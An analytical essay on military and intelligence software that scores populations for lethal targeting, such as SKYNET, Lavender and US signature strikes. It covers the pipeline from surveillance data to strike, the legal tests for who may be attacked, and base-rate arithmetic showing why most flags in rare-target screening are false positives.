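# Base Rates, Thresholds and Changing Target Definitions in Lethal Classification Systems

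## Screening a population for people to kill

Some armed forces and intelligence services use software to search whole populations for people they may kill. The software scores each person on how closely their phone records and other surveillance data resemble those of known militants, and staff then work through the highest scorers. Most public information concerns the United States and Israel. The United States used phone data from its National Security Agency (NSA) to hunt suspected militants in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Israel first used such a scoring tool in Gaza in 2021, according to one of its officers, whose account Human Rights Watch (2024) analysed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a paper on how soldiers and civilians respond to algorithmic advice, notes that US forces are also using AI to speed up targeting more generally in the war against Iran.

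Whatever the technology, a search like this classifies people. It separates a target class, the people a military treats as lawful or approved to attack, from everyone else. Banks classify card payments similarly to catch fraud. The US National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) observed that the methods often work well for fraud because the databases are highly structured and constant use improves the tools. The same committee thought the automated identification of terrorists was neither feasible nor desirable. Much of its case was that terrorists are few, they hide, and the data about them are poor. Software has improved greatly since 2008, but better software does not remove these problems.

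### From a phone record to a strike

No public document traces one person through the whole sequence, but American and Israeli sources together cover every step. The example here is an imagined man who owns a phone in a territory under surveillance.

A man's record begins before anyone suspects him. The Israeli tools used in Gaza apparently depend on continuous surveillance of all Palestinian residents, according to Human Rights Watch, and on data from before the war. The Washington Post, in an investigation published fourteen months into that war, described a single repository, "the pool", for intercepted communications, satellite footage and material from social networks. The man's record there consists of a number, an address, some contacts and the places he has been. Errors can enter at this stage. The National Research Council warned that when databases lack a unique identifier for each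 person, matching them can merge different people's records into one file. Its 2008 committee knew of no measure in systematic use for how accurate such matches were. If a stranger's calls are added to the man's file, the error carries into every later step.

Software then reduces the record to features, which are measurable facts about him. Each feature is a proxy for something that nobody can observe directly, in this case membership of an armed group. People familiar with Lavender, the best-known Israeli scoring tool, told the Post that a score could rise if someone shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appeared in Hamas files, or often changed address and phone number. Families who flee bombing also change address and phone number.

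A model combines the features into a score. Human Rights Watch believes that the Israeli tool relies on "positive unlabeled learning". In this method, engineers give an algorithm data on some people the military already suspects and on a much larger number of unlabeled people, and the algorithm looks for the suspects' traits among the unlabeled people. Leaked slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) show that the NSA tried something similar on about 55 million phone identities in Pakistan.

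The system flags anyone who scores above a chosen threshold. Human Rights Watch reports that in the Israeli case, officers choose it. A man who scores 83 out of 100 is not flagged when the threshold is 85, but if an officer lowers it to 80, he goes on a list even though he has done nothing new.

American staff compiled a "baseball card" on a listed target, a profile of the person's relationships and daily habits. According to The Intercept's *The Kill Chain*, which draws on a leaked 2013 Pentagon study, the card for a target in Yemen or Somalia went from a special operations task force to the regional command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the secretary of defense, a committee of senior advisers and finally the president, whose approval opened a 60-day window for a strike. The strike required "near certainty" that the target was present, based on two forms of intelligence with nothing to contradict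 them. This procedure was for known individuals. A signature strike is an attack on unidentified people whose behaviour matches a pattern linked to militants, so there may be no name to put on a card. Israel's official procedure has fewer steps. According to an IDF (2024) account last updated in October 2026, a human analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

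Somebody then has to find the man. The Intercept (2014) reported that American drones carried a device that imitated a phone mast, forced his phone to connect to it, and located the phone to within 30 feet. In Gaza, a tool called Where's Daddy? alerts operators when a listed person enters a particular place, often the family home. After the strike, analysts decide who died and what to call them. American forces called this cycle "find, fix, finish, exploit, analyze." The last two steps feed the next search, so the label an analyst gives a dead man may become part of the ground truth, the labels engineers treat as correct when they train a system or count its errors.

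### Four outcomes

A classifier with two classes has four possible results. It can correctly flag a member of the target class, fail to flag a member (a miss), flag someone outside the class (a false positive), or correctly leave that person unflagged. The figures below are invented. They describe a population of 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 belong to the target class, and a system that correctly flags 90% of the members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

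| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Non-members | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of the screened population that belongs to the target class, here 1,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.1%. The miss rate is the share of members the system fails to flag, 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags, 9,990 in 999,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged people who are members, 900 in 10,890, or about 8%.

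People regularly confuse the false positive rate with the chance that a flag is wrong. Both count the same errors, but the false positive rate divides them by all the non-members, a huge group, while the chance that a flag is wrong divides them by only the people flagged. In the table, that chance is about 92%. An officer who hears "1% false positives" and concludes that 99 of every 100 people on the list are militants has used the wrong denominator. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because this system classifies 989,910 people correctly, or 99%, even though most of its flags are wrong.

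Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example of screening 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, with a test more accurate than the research on polygraphs supports. With a threshold low enough to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also failed. With a higher threshold, only 39 loyal employees failed, but 8 spies passed, even though the test classified more than 99.5% of the staff correctly.

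### Searching everyone and testing a suspect

Screening means searching a whole population for unknown members, while confirming means testing one person already suspected on other grounds. The same software can do both, but its precision can differ greatly between them. Suppose informants and captured documents have narrowed the field to 1,000 people, half of whom are members. The invented system from the table would flag 450 members and 5 others, raising its precision from 8% to 99% with no change to the code.

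The 2003 polygraph committee also distinguished screening questions from questions about a specific incident. If the question is whether someone took a file home yesterday, the facts determine the right answer. Screening questions have to be generic, and the committee found no agency with clear and stable criteria for judging the answers. Asking whether a man fired a rocket on Tuesday is like asking about the file, but asking whether he is a militant is much closer to a screening question, because the answer depends on what the person asking means by "militant".

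Screening can still be useful. Doctors screen with imperfect tests, usually when they have a better one for the patients who test positive. The committee likewise advised that a positive polygraph result should trigger a detailed investigation and nothing more. The military equivalent is a rule that a flag starts an inquiry, which helps only if the inquiry brings in new information. A former drone operator for the US Joint Special Operations Command told The Intercept that strikes required at least two sources of intelligence, but that both often consisted of NSA data.

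### The man and his phone

Even if the man is correctly identified as a member, the missile goes to wherever his phone is, and a membership score doesn't measure whether he is the one holding it. The NSA tracks a selector, an identifier such as a phone number or the identity of a SIM card. The former drone operator said that some targets had as many as 16 SIM cards, while others, unaware of the tracking, lent their phones to friends, spouses or children. "We're not going after people – we're going after their phones," he said. The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary* explains that American operators used "touchdown" to mean that a strike had neutralised the phone and "jackpot" to mean that it had killed the intended person.

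A strike can go wrong because it hits someone other than the intended person, or because the intended person does not belong to the target class. The operator recalled that some Taliban leaders collected everyone's SIM cards at meetings, shook them up in a bag and handed them out again. A missile aimed at one of those cards might well kill a fighter other than the intended one. If a child borrows a targeted phone, the selector is correct but the person holding it is outside the target class. The Post reported the opposite problem in Gaza, where soldiers matched live photographs of people in their homes against stored images of Hamas members. One soldier said that the matches seemed accurate, but that some colleagues worried nobody was checking whether the people in them were still active members.

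The two kinds of error compound. Suppose, again with invented figures, that careful review has raised precision to 80% and that the listed man is holding his phone in nine strikes out of ten. If the errors are unrelated, about 72 strikes in 100 hit a listed man who really is a member.

### What outsiders can know

Governments classify these tools, and leaked documents are the closest thing outsiders have to an inside record. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, supplied many of the files behind The Intercept's reporting, and the Pentagon study came from a separate leak. These documents are incomplete, and each describes a programme at a single date. When The Intercept asked whether the approval process had changed since the study, the White House's National Security Council would not say.

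Testimony fills in what documents omit, above all how people behaved under pressure. Most of the Israeli witnesses are anonymous, and the Post points out that describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. They are also hard to count. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) rests on six intelligence officers who spoke to one journalist, Yuval Abraham, for +972 Magazine and Local Call, so the three outlets count as one source of evidence. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained documents. Its account of the scoring agrees with theirs, which is real support, though some of the same people may have spoken to both. Human Rights Watch drew partly on press reports and added technical analysis and some data that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake. It could not document when or where the military used the tools,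 or what other intelligence the military used with them, and the military never answered its letter.

The IDF told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. But before the war, the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had publicly boasted of a tool that could pick out dangerous individuals "from a pool of people fed to the system". Ynetnews, the Israeli site that covered the talk, reported that in 2021 the pool consisted of known militants, which is closer to sorting suspects than to screening a population. The presentation that Human Rights Watch examined, however, described a tool for finding new militants. This description is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial, but it doesn't show how anyone used the tool after October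 2023.

Much of the dispute is about whether the software helps analysts process intelligence or nominates targets, a distinction drawn in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military decision-support software. The Israeli military describes the first kind of tool, while its anonymous officers describe the second, whose suggestions some of them approved in seconds. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, argued that both could be telling the truth, the military about the design and the rules, and the officers about what happened in the first weeks of the war. The military had announced 3,600 targets struck in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott guessed that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty at a time. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected below the article that not every target file needs a lawyer, and that unnamed sources should be treated with far more caution than Elliott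 had shown. Cox is right that the arithmetic cannot prove anyone skipped a review, particularly as staff may have vetted some of those targets before the war. But Elliott's distinction between rules and practice holds up without the arithmetic. A published procedure is good evidence of what the rules require. Testimony is usually the only evidence of what a particular officer did on a particular night, and it deserves more weight when separate witnesses agree or an official document supports it.

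Error rates are the hardest information to find, and the SKYNET slides are unusual in containing any. The National Research Council's 2008 committee examined American programmes that used automated database analysis to detect terrorist activity, and found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated them.

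## Who counts as a target: legal categories, signatures and proxies

Counting a classifier's errors requires first defining who belongs to the target class. This is easy for a regular army, because the state enlists its soldiers and they wear uniforms. The enemy may attack a soldier whether he fires a rifle or cooks, until he surrenders, falls wounded or leaves the service. Insurgent groups rarely have enlistment papers, and their fighters may live at home, wear ordinary clothes and farm during the day. Whether an enemy may attack such a man depends on his actions and his role, which phone records and drone cameras don't measure directly.

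### The legal tests

Both 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions protect civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", but neither defines "direct part". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) worked on a definition with groups of 40 to 50 experts from 2003 to 2008. The resulting *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), written by ICRC legal adviser Nils Melzer, is not legally binding. It gives the ICRC's own reading, and the experts disagreed on several points.

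Under the guidance, an act is direct participation only if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy legally protected people or things. It must cause that harm in a single step, or be an integral part of a specific operation that does. And its purpose must be to help one side of the conflict against another. A lookout at an ambush meets all three conditions, even if the ambush would have worked without him. A thief who steals army equipment for himself harms the army but fails the third, because he isn't trying to help either side. A farmer who feeds the fighters fails the second, because food only maintains their capacity to do harm, even if they would starve without it. The second condition also excludes financiers, propagandists and most weapons makers. Melzer chose this standard because a looser one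 would cover the entire war effort, and with it much of the population.

A civilian who meets the conditions loses protection only while preparing for the specific act, travelling to it, carrying it out and returning. Melzer accepted that this "revolving door" makes it harder for armies to respond. He defended it partly by arguing that even repeated participation does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next. Software that scores people on their past behaviour relies on similar inferences.

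Members of organised armed groups come under a different rule. The guidance defines a member as someone with a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves preparing, carrying out or commanding hostile acts. The enemy may attack members at any time, including at home, from the day they take up this role until they give it up. If full-time fighters regained protection every evening, they would have an advantage over soldiers, whom the enemy can attack at any hour. A trained recruit can count as a member before his first attack. Recruiters, trainers, financiers and smugglers who work for the group remain civilians unless they also fight. Melzer rejected family ties and "abstract affiliation" as tests of membership because they can lead to error and abuse.

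Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasted the ICRC guidance with the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual, which defines targets more broadly. Under the manual, US forces may attack anyone who is "formally or functionally" part of a hostile armed group, even if that person's own job does not involve fighting. Evidence of membership can include an oath of loyalty, acting on the group's orders or using its secret routes.

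The argument for the wider class is equal treatment. An army cook is a lawful target, so it seems odd that an insurgent brigade's cook should not be. But the army cook enlisted and wears a uniform, while the insurgents' cook may be a cousin who sends food. The disagreement matters for software because calls and meetings are fairly good evidence that a man has some connection with a group but poor evidence of his job in it. An army that counts every functional member as a target can make more use of contact data than one that must show a combat role, but it will have more trouble telling members from their relatives, customers and neighbours.

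Melzer records that in 2006 Israel's High Court of Justice held that members of independent Palestinian armed groups were civilians. But the court also held that a member who had made such a group his "home" and carried out a chain of attacks with short rests between them was not protected from attack even during the rests.

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires armies to treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. Melzer applied the same presumption to doubts about whether someone belongs to an armed group and whether an act is direct participation in hostilities. The United States never ratified the Protocol and added a comparable presumption to its manual only in 2023. Melzer did not require the certainty of a criminal trial, and how much certainty armies require in practice is a separate matter of policy. For a classifier, the presumption makes "civilian" the default label,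 which a person should keep when the data about them are thin.

### Signatures in place of names

Until 2008, American drone operators hunting militants in Pakistan had to confirm a suspected leader's identity before attacking. *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, Zenko's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, uses press reports to trace how that rule changed. Early that year, President George W. Bush's administration let operators strike a convoy that had the characteristics of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, provided they judged the risk to civilians low. It loosened the rule again that summer, adopting what an official called a sort of "reasonable man" standard: "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it."

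Zenko dated the first signature strike to November 2002, when a CIA drone in Yemen destroyed a car carrying Abu Ali al-Harithi, a planner in the al-Qaeda cell that had bombed the American warship USS Cole. The term is a stretch for al-Harithi, because an NSA analyst had recognised his voice on a satellite phone in the car. It better fits the other five people killed, for whom being men in his car was enough to make them targets. The Americans did not know who was travelling with him, and one passenger turned out to be a US citizen. They did know that the men and women in the group had split into separate vehicles. "If the women hadn't gotten into another car, we wouldn't have fired," an official said.

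The CIA had practical reasons to define targets by behaviour instead of by name. Most of the people it was killing were too junior for anyone to have identified them, but drones could watch a place for days and record what people did there. Reuters reported in 2010 that only 8% of the 500 militants killed by drones since 2008 were leaders or organisers of middle rank or above, a figure that the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller quoted in Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012). By 2012, many signature strikes followed long observation of a "pattern of life", with algorithms picking out individual movements and networks from the video, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (2012), a post on a blog about war and space.

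President Barack Obama was uneasy about signature strikes at first. The journalist Daniel Klaidman, whom Zenko cites, wrote that a CIA official told the new president there were "a lot of military-age males down there" linked to terrorist activity, but had no names for them. "That's not good enough for me," Obama replied. He still let the practice continue in Pakistan, and in April 2012 he approved it for Yemen. The CIA renamed it "terrorist attack disruption strike", though many of the reported signatures involved no attack in progress.

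The Obama administration never published the signatures. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collected what officials had told reporters about them between 2008 and early 2013. The signatures reported for Pakistan included training camps, travel in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound, possession of explosives, large groups of armed men, and consorting with known militants. Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, described armed men getting into pickup trucks and heading for the Afghan border. Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan, said the definition was a man aged 20 to 40. Another official reported a joke that the CIA took "three guys doing jumping jacks" for a training camp. The rules in Yemen were supposed to be stricter, requiring a plot against Americans, such as a truck fitted out to attack the embassy in Sanaa, but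 experts told ProPublica that some strikes there seemed to have hit local militants.

These accounts are fragmentary and mostly anonymous, and they don't establish whether any one signature was ever enough by itself. An official insisted in 2010 that the CIA struck only people whose actions over time had made the threat obvious. If so, a man's age may have been only one of many pieces of evidence against him. Munter's description suggests that it was sometimes much of the evidence.

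### Heller's two questions

Heller, then at Melbourne Law School, gave the most systematic legal analysis of the signatures. He thought the United States had conflated whether a state may violate another country's territory with whether it may kill a particular person. Self-defence may justify the first, but the state still needs a legal ground for the second. In a lecture reported by the UCLA International Institute (2013), he proposed asking of each strike whether the behaviour, if it occurred, would make the person a lawful target, and whether there was enough evidence that it occurred. A strike is lawful only if the answer to both is yes.

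By his count officials had used some 14 signatures or more. The lecture covered six of them.

| Signature | Heller's view | Limits he set |
|---|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Can justify a strike | Simply being armed does not count |
| A known al-Qaeda compound | Can justify a strike | A mainly civilian compound is a target only while in military use |
| "Facilitating" terrorism | Depends on the meaning | Guiding fighters or supplying ammunition in battle counts; recruiting, propaganda, money, food and lodging do not |
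| Military-age male in an area of terrorist activity | Never | |
| Consorting with known militants | Never | |
| Armed men in trucks in al-Qaeda territory | Never | |

Better evidence would not fix the last three, though the UCLA report attributes their failure to weak evidence. Perfect video of a man of 30 in a district where al-Qaeda operates would show only that he is about 30 and lives there. Likewise, perfect video of a man meeting other people would show only that he met them. In August 2012 a drone strike in Yemen killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, a cleric who had preached against al-Qaeda, and his relative Waleed, a policeman, while they were meeting three strangers. Their family's lawsuit, which FindLaw reproduces, alleges that the two were collateral damage in a signature strike. The Yemeni government ordered a "condolence" payment of about $55,000. A Yemeni security official later offered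 a relative $100,000 in US dollars and said it came from the American government, but he retracted that claim when the family asked for it in writing.

Heller (2013), in *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, concluded that some signature strikes clearly comply with the law of war, while others either violate it or would be lawful only with evidence that the United States was unlikely to have. Human rights law applies outside armed conflict, and he thought it would prohibit most of the strikes that the law of war permits. The United States denied that human rights law governed any of its signature strikes. The dispute over which law applies has returned with the American attacks on alleged drug boats.

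Heller's analysis supports one part of the official defence, that a strike need not depend on knowing the target's name. Soldiers have always fired on strangers in enemy uniform, and a uniform is a kind of signature, though one that an army adopts so that its members can be recognised. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in 2010 about a compound where unknown people were assembling a car bomb. A crew that has watched them do it has better evidence of danger than an analyst with a name and a list of phone contacts.

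However, the law on bomb-making is less settled than this example suggests. Under Melzer's guidance, assembling a device in a workshop is usually indirect participation because somebody still has to plant it, though the ICRC's experts split over whether to make an exception for the improvised bombs of armed groups. Preparing a bomb for a specific attack is direct participation, but a camera may show the same scene in both cases. Under the American approach, the difference hardly matters as long as the bomb-maker works for a hostile group. Heller also goes further than Melzer in approving strikes on people moving weapons, since Melzer would protect a civilian taking ammunition from a factory to a port. The argument from explosives is therefore sound for a bomb on its way to a target but contestable for a workshop. It does not justify signatures based on a person's age or associates, which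 need a separate defence and have not had a good one.

### Target profiles

In *Target profiles*, a discussion paper published in August 2019 by Article 36, a British non-profit that campaigns on weapons, Richard Moyes defined a target profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. Such a system attacks a type of thing whenever and wherever its sensors detect the matching pattern, whereas a gunner or bomber crew attacks at a time and place that a person has chosen.

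Moyes's plainest example is the landmine. Under the treaties, an anti-personnel mine is designed to explode when a person approaches or touches it. The profile of a common model is any weight above 10 kilograms, which fits a soldier, a child or a sheep. An anti-vehicle mine that needs 150 kilograms kills fewer people by mistake only because fewer things weigh that much. In each case, the things that will set off the mine never exactly match the things the designer meant to hit. Narrowing the profile loses real targets, as raising a threshold does, while a cruder profile needs tighter limits on where and when a commander uses the weapon. Mismatches also accumulate the longer a system runs and the more varied the things it encounters.

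The paper is about weapons that fire without anyone evaluating the sensor data, so a drone crew that studies video before firing is not strictly using a target profile, and neither is an officer who works through a list of scores. Moyes's advice to commanders still applies to them. He argued that a commander must know everything that fits the profile, including whatever he doesn't intend to attack, because otherwise he can't judge the likely harm to civilians. For signatures, that would mean asking who else in the valley drives in convoy, carries a rifle or visits the same compound. With a profile built by machine learning, an officer may be unable to list the false positives in advance, because they need not resemble the target in any way that a person would notice.

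Article 36 also objects to systems like this for reasons unrelated to error. Moyes wrote that even a profile that never made an error would reduce people to data points and kill them as the source of a signal. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) repeats its call for new binding rules. Many soldiers would answer that shelling does not treat its victims as individuals either.

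The legal tests depend on a man's role, the purpose of his acts and whether he is still involved, while the data record where his phone has been, whom he called and what he seemed to be carrying. An analyst can sometimes infer the legal facts by combining these data with informants' reports, intercepted conversations or captured papers. The difficulty varies greatly from man to man.

### Seven hard cases

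No legal definition makes a civil defence worker a target while he pulls people out of collapsed buildings, and Additional Protocol I gives civil defence organisations specific protection on top of the general rule for civilians. He can still look suspicious in the data, because he talks to officials, hurries towards places that have just been bombed and, where militants run the territory, may work for a service they run. Zenko notes that the CIA staggered some of its strikes so that the later ones killed rescuers. An Israeli intelligence source has alleged that the data used to train Lavender included civil defence workers. The facts that would protect him are ordinary, such as a staff list, a marked vehicle or the timing of his journeys compared with the timing of the strikes. But his protection should not depend on software that recognises his emblem. Moyes pointed out that such a system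 shifts the burden onto civilians to identify themselves, when the law requires the attacker to have evidence against them.

A police officer under a militant government is a more difficult case, since he has a gun, a uniform and perhaps a salary from the enemy. Melzer's guidance still treats him as a civilian if he does police work. Using force to stop looting or put down a riot exercises authority over a population and isn't designed to help one side of the war against the other. A governing movement also has political and administrative branches, whose staff are not part of its armed wing. The officer becomes a target if the authorities have incorporated his unit into their fighting forces, or if he also has a combat role. The American test gives more room to argue that he is functionally part of the group, especially if he takes orders from its commanders. A payroll record would show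 that he is a policeman, and calls to militants would be normal in his job, so neither settles the matter, but evidence of where his unit was during the fighting might.

Journalists who interview militants don't meet any legal definition of a target. Even a man who writes the militants' propaganda is a civilian under the guidance. But a reporter fits the signature "consorting with known militants" better than many militants do, since he seeks them out, travels to see them and keeps their numbers. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, a US lawsuit, the journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem said he was present at four aerial attacks in Syria in June 2016, two of them on his news network's office. He inferred that he was on an American kill list, which the government has never confirmed. Anyone who looked up his published interviews could see why he had contacted militants, but his call records alone would not show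 this.

Under the ICRC test, a courier's status depends on what he carries. If he brings a gun crew the position of the troops it is about to shell, he takes a direct part in hostilities, and if he does this regularly he has a continuous combat function. If he brings letters and cash, he is a civilian, and Heller would likewise leave out financing and logistical support. US forces could treat him as part of the group in either case. His phone would show the same trips and contacts whichever he carried. The American think tank CNAS (2013) observed in a discussion of Heller's lecture that without several types of intelligence gathered over a long period, it is hard to tell whether people are directly involved even in a hostile group's infrastructure. For a courier, the deciding evidence is usually the content of a message.

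Under Melzer's guidance, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities. A civilian who drives the same load from a factory to a port is not, although the truck is a lawful target and the attacker must count the driver's probable death as a civilian loss when weighing the strike. A driver who doesn't know there is a bomb on board keeps his protection. The US military commission that tried Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's driver, reasoned along similar lines in 2007 about a car carrying two surface-to-air missiles close to the fighting. Because a drone can follow a truck to its destination, this is one of the few cases where surveillance alone might supply the decisive fact, though it can't show what the driver knows.

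Under the guidance, a former member who fought for ten years and stopped last spring is a civilian again if he has left his combat role for good. He doesn't have to announce it. A lasting move away from the group and a return to ordinary life are enough. A man who served and went home but would return if called is like a reservist, and is also a civilian until he is called back. A state may still prosecute either man for what he did. Almost everything a scoring system holds on the former member dates from when he was still a fighter, including his appearance in captured files and his years of calls to people who are still fighting. The evidence that he has left is mostly an absence of activity, which could also mean that he has become more careful. The presumption of civilian status covers doubts like this, but it helps him only if someone notices that the evidence against him is old.

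Where most men are armed, carrying a weapon does not by itself put a man in any legal category of target, as Heller said of Yemen. It is also weak evidence that he is a militant. Suppose, with invented figures, that a district has 10,000 men, of whom 100 are militants, and that 90% of the militants and 80% of the other men carry rifles. A drone would see 90 armed militants and 7,920 other armed men, so seeing a rifle would raise the chance that a given man is a militant only from 1% to about 1.1%. Suppose also that 10 of the militants and only one other man handle explosives. Ten of those eleven men are militants, so handling explosives is a much more reliable signature, but it identifies only a tenth of the district's militants.

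## Base rates and the growth of false positives

In the imaginary district of 10,000 men, handling explosives was much better evidence that a man was a militant than carrying a rifle was. A classifier's flag is the same kind of evidence. Its value depends on how much more often the system flags militants than non-militants, and on how common militants are in the population.

### From error rates to precision

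Call the base rate b, the miss rate m and the false positive rate f. Of everyone the system screens, a share b × (1 − m) are members with a flag, and a share (1 − b) × f are non-members with a flag. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for reasoning back from a piece of evidence to its likely cause. It is easier to use with odds, which compare members and non-members directly. Odds of 1 to 9 mean one member for every nine non-members, the same as a base rate of 10%. Dividing the flagged members by the flagged non-members gives:

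odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (1 − m) ÷ f

The fraction at the end, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the system is to flag a member than a non-member. For the rifles, which 90% of the militants and 80% of the other men carried, it is about 1.1. Only 10% of the militants handled explosives, but so did just one of the 9,900 other men, which gives a ratio of 990. A ratio that high turns odds of 1 to 99 that a man is a militant into odds of 10 to 1.

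The table shows how a hypothetical classifier would perform on two hypothetical populations of a million people each. The classifier misses 50% of members and wrongly flags 0.5% of non-members, so its likelihood ratio is 100.

| | Members rare | Members common |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.1% | 10% |
| Members | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Members flagged | 500 | 50,000 |
| Non-members flagged | 4,995 | 4,500 |
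| Odds before the flag | 1 to 999 | 1 to 9 |
| Odds after the flag | 100 to 999 | 100 to 9 |
| Precision | about 9% | about 92% |

The software is the same in both columns and wrongly flags nearly the same number of people in each. Precision differs because the second population has a hundred times as many members to find.

Suppose a commander wants 90% precision in a population where 1 person in 1,000 is a member, and accepts that the system will miss half the members. A flag then has to raise the odds that a person is a member from 1 to 999 to 9 to 1, which takes a likelihood ratio of 8,991. The false positive rate can be no higher than 0.5 ÷ 8,991, or about 1 in 18,000. The invented classifier's rate is 1 in 200, about 90 times too high. Even a system that found every member would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 9,000, because it would only double the number of correct flags.

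### What "99.9% accurate" can mean

If a vendor's claim of 99.9% accuracy means that the system classifies 99.9% of people correctly, a program that never flags anybody meets it wherever members of the target group make up 0.1% of the population. If the claim means that the false positive and false negative rates are both 0.1%, the share of flags that are correct still depends on the base rate. With one member per 1,000 people, half the flags are correct. With 3,000 members among 300 million people, only about 1% are. Kim Taipale, the head of a research centre on security technology, worked through the larger case for a US Senate committee in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007) and got 2,997 correct flags and 299,997 wrong ones. He was defending data mining, the automated search of large databases for patterns, as a tool against terrorism, but he treated this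 part of the arithmetic as undisputed.

An accuracy figure can also come from a test set whose mix of people is very different from the real population. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained software to tell photographs of convicted men from photographs of other men, and the work drew fierce criticism. In their reply, *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016), they applied Bayes' theorem to their own classifier, which flagged 89% of the convicted men and 7% of the others. Using a crime rate of 0.36% for China, they calculated that a man it flagged had a 4.39% chance of being a criminal. With the same error rates, roughly nine in ten flags would be right in their sample, where nearly half the men had convictions. Wu and Zhang also admitted that treating court convictions as ground truth had been a serious oversight, so the error rates are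 doubtful.

### From computer break-ins to terrorists

Computer security engineers met this problem before counterterrorism officials did. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered software that watches a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small site that generated a million log records a day and suffered two break-ins, each leaving traces in about ten records, so only about 20 records in a million were signs of an intruder. Even a detector that caught all of them would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

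He doubted that anyone would still be checking the alarms by then. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without attracting proportionally more intruders.

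Axelsson then compared his requirement with published test results. Several detectors produced between ten and a thousand times too many false alarms, but a few came close to meeting the requirement, at least on their test data. He concluded that proving such systems inadequate would take as much work as proving them adequate, so his paper leaves open whether engineers can meet the requirement.

After the attacks of September 2001, critics applied the same arithmetic to proposals to search the records of the whole American population for terrorists. The best known was Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme. In January 2003 the policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, wrote to the Senate that even a system with 99.9% accuracy, run monthly, could wrongly identify 3 million citizens a year. Jensen, Rattigan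 and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, pointed out that this total assumed the system would misidentify mostly different people each month. A classifier is more likely to pick out the same people repeatedly, so the annual figure could be up to ten times too high, but those people would stay on the list.

The security writer Bruce Schneier reached far larger numbers by counting events instead of people. His essay *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, from the mid-2000s, assumed a trillion emails, calls, purchases and other events a year, ten of them belonging to real plots. He calculated a billion false alarms for every plot found. Even raising the false-positive accuracy to an "absurd 99.9999 percent" left 2,750 false alarms a day. These results depend heavily on the choice to count events. A real plot involves many calls and purchases, so an analyst who groups them by person or by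 cell faces a base rate much higher than one in 100 billion. Schneier's numbers are a good reason not to react to single events, but they don't carry over to systems that score people.

*Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), by Jeff Jonas, a chief scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is the most influential statement of the case against searching for terrorists by pattern. Jonas and Harper gave two reasons why such searches would fail. First, terrorist attacks are too few and too different from one another to train a model on, whereas credit card companies see thousands of frauds a year. Second, false positives would swamp the investigators. They compared the search to a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 1,000. Screening 300 million Americans would find 297,000 patients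 and send nearly 3 million healthy people for a biopsy.

The objection that models have too few examples to learn from is weaker in a war than in domestic counterterrorism. An army fighting an insurgency of thousands may hold captured membership files, prisoners' statements and years of intercepted calls. Even for terrorism, Taipale argued that models could learn from more common preliminary acts, such as weapons purchases, money transfers and attendance at training camps. But many people buy weapons or send money for ordinary reasons, so false positives remain a problem.

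Jonas and Harper describe one real case as well as their hypothetical one. After the 2001 attacks Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint, wrote software to search for people in America with characteristics, including ethnicity and religion, that he thought suggested links to terrorism. It produced 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. Jonas and Harper called this a false positive rate of more than 99%, but that figure is the share of the flags that were wrong. The false positive rate is the share of non-hijackers who were flagged, which was about 1 in 250,000 if the software searched the whole population. On the same assumption, hijackers were more than 60,000 times as common on the list as in the country. The software still missed 14 of the 19 hijackers, even though Asher was looking for the people behind an attack that had already happened.

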